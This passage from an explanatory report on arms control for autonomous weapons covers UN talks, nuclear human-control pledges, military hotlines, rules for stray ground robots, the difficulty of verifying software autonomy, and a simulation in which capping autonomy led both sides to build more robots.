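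Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate is said to have told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wanted binding rules, but the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) also describes an agreement to hold two more years of discussion, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". It keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, though either can veto any result.

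The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers might make such weapons less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to fight a fast war in which nuclear weapons could be used.

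### Nuclear pledges, hotlines and rules of the road

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The United States has made that promise with Britain and France and, separately, with China. Russia joined neither pledge. The Senate committee's bill would make part of the promise American law by forbidding the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch. According to Liang, the bill would not forbid the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets. These promises would prevent a launch that no person had ordered, but they wouldn't help a president who has to decide within minutes whether to launch while conventional attacks are destroying early-warning radars.

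A hotline is too slow for the first minutes of a machine-speed clash, but it can keep the fighting from continuing into a second day. In May 2025, by India's account, Pakistan's head of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed that firing would stop in less than an hour and a half. Reports of drones and explosions continued into the night. A hotline also depends on honest answers. In February 2018, American officers in Syria used a line to the Russian military to ask about an approaching force, and the Russians denied that it was theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many Russian mercenaries. Neither government widened the fighting, and the denial may have helped by letting both avoid treating it as a battle between their countries.

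Calls between governments sometimes go unanswered in a crisis. China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, and Stanford's Hoover Institution have proposed rules of the road for uncrewed systems. One naval precedent is a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union barred their warships from practising attacks by aiming weapons at each other. A 1989 US-Soviet agreement is closer to the river problem, because it covered soldiers and equipment that crossed a border by mistake. However, it was partly about "unintentional actions" by military personnel, so parts of it might not apply to a stray robot with no one aboard.

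Two armies could agree on rules for ground robots that stray across the line between them. For example, each side could treat a single robot as lost until it fires, and the robot's owner could keep its weapon pointed away from the other side and send a named team to collect it. These rules would help most if both governments wanted to avoid war. A government planning to seize territory could pass off its first robots as strays and gain several minutes before the other side responded.

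### The verification problem

Arms control has usually worked by counting objects. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched. Autonomy is much harder to count, because the same vehicle can switch from remote to autonomous operation from one day to the next.

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous attack, and a state with 1,000 ground robots secretly puts banned software on 50 of them. Inspectors who check 50 robots at random have about a 93% chance of finding at least one, if they can recognise the software. Those would be good odds for a missile treaty, but the state could install the software the night after the inspection, perhaps by radio and on all 1,000 robots at once. Few armies would let inspectors read the code instead, because an enemy who knows how a robot recognises a tank can build a decoy that fools it.

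The number of operators is better evidence of whether people approve attacks. In the earlier queueing example, one person could approve attacks for about a dozen robots before delays became serious. At that ratio, a force with 10,000 robots in action would need more than 800 operators on duty, and a rival that could find control stations for only 50 would have reason to suspect that robots were attacking without human approval. Finding enough operators wouldn't prove that the state would use them, because it could train 800, show them to inspectors and bypass them on the first day of the war.

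In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon record the operator's command for every attack. The army would give an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the record. Inspectors could then demand the full record of a suspicious attack. This could expose a forged record and give soldiers evidence against false accusations. But inspectors would first have to learn that the attack had happened, and in a short war their findings would come too late to affect the outcome.

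### When limits produce more robots

Even a limit that both sides keep may have unwelcome effects. In *Modelling a race for autonomy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Wilmes (2023) simulated 30 years of competition between two invented countries. One was richer, more advanced and had higher ethical standards, while the other was behind but had a faster-growing economy. The model tracked each country's spending, technology and robots as it responded to the other's build-up, under many combinations of starting conditions.

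Without any limits, the weaker country tended to close the gap with better autonomous systems rather than more of them, and it won most of the arms races that followed. Wilmes then capped the level of autonomy for both countries. The cap prevented some races but did not significantly reduce their number. Since neither country could compete on quality, both built more systems instead. Under the cap, the richer country lost whether or not a race took place.

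Two other approaches worked better in the model. In one, the richer country restricted its rival's access to money, components and skilled researchers. It then won in most scenarios, except where it demanded too much human control over its own robots. In the other, the two countries reacted less strongly to each other's build-up, and fewer races occurred.

The model leaves out war and trade and can't distinguish offensive from defensive robots. Leaving out trade probably makes restricting a rival look better than it is, since countries often depend on their rivals' components too. Wilmes also doubts that anyone could enforce a cap on autonomy, because robots have civilian uses and autonomy is hard to measure.

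The result is still a useful warning for anyone who expects a cap to save money. It reveals little about escalation, because the model measures a build-up by its size and cost. Ten thousand robots that wait for a person's approval could be safer in a crisis than three thousand that don't.

### Restraint without a treaty

The case for mutual limits is that most of the advantage of speed disappears when both sides have it. In the Lanchester example, doubling both killing rates only shortened the battle. If both governments kept requiring human approval, neither would lose much strength relative to the other, and both would have more time to stop the fighting.

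If only one side requires human approval, and waiting for it halves that side's killing rate, then by the same square law it would need about 41% more robots to compensate, and it would have to find operators for them. Petraeus and Flanagan expect the side that waits for approval to lose. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have made a milder version of this argument, saying that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Since neither side can verify that the other requires approval, each has to plan for the possibility that it doesn't.

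This objection is strong against giving up autonomous attack unilaterally, but much weaker against measures that mainly keep a government in control of its own machines.

| Measure | What it would help prevent | Worth adopting if the rival refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time limits | Unordered escalation | Yes. They also reduce attacks on friendly troops |
| Cap on automatic fire | Unordered escalation | Only at a quiet border, since decoys can exhaust it |
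| Recall order | Unordered escalation; nuclear use by a losing side | Yes |
| Soldiers at sensitive borders | Unordered escalation | Often, if the army has enough of them |
| Separate nuclear command posts | Nuclear use | Usually, if they can survive an attack |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Nuclear use | Yes. It protects against one's own false alarms |
| Human approval of each attack | Decisions too fast for people to stop | Only where seconds don't decide the fight |
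| Hotlines and rules of the road | Unordered escalation | No. They take two |

A reliable recall order is as useful to generals as to diplomats, because a robot that can't be stopped will eventually shoot at its own side. One cautious army can also sometimes get an exchange of fire to die down, even if the other responds with too much force. An army can therefore adopt these measures without the trust a treaty requires, and test them in its own exercises.

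Time limits on robots' permission to attack are easy to abandon. A government whose front line is collapsing could extend that permission from 30 minutes to a week with one software update. The enemy would probably find out only when the robots kept attacking after a ceasefire.
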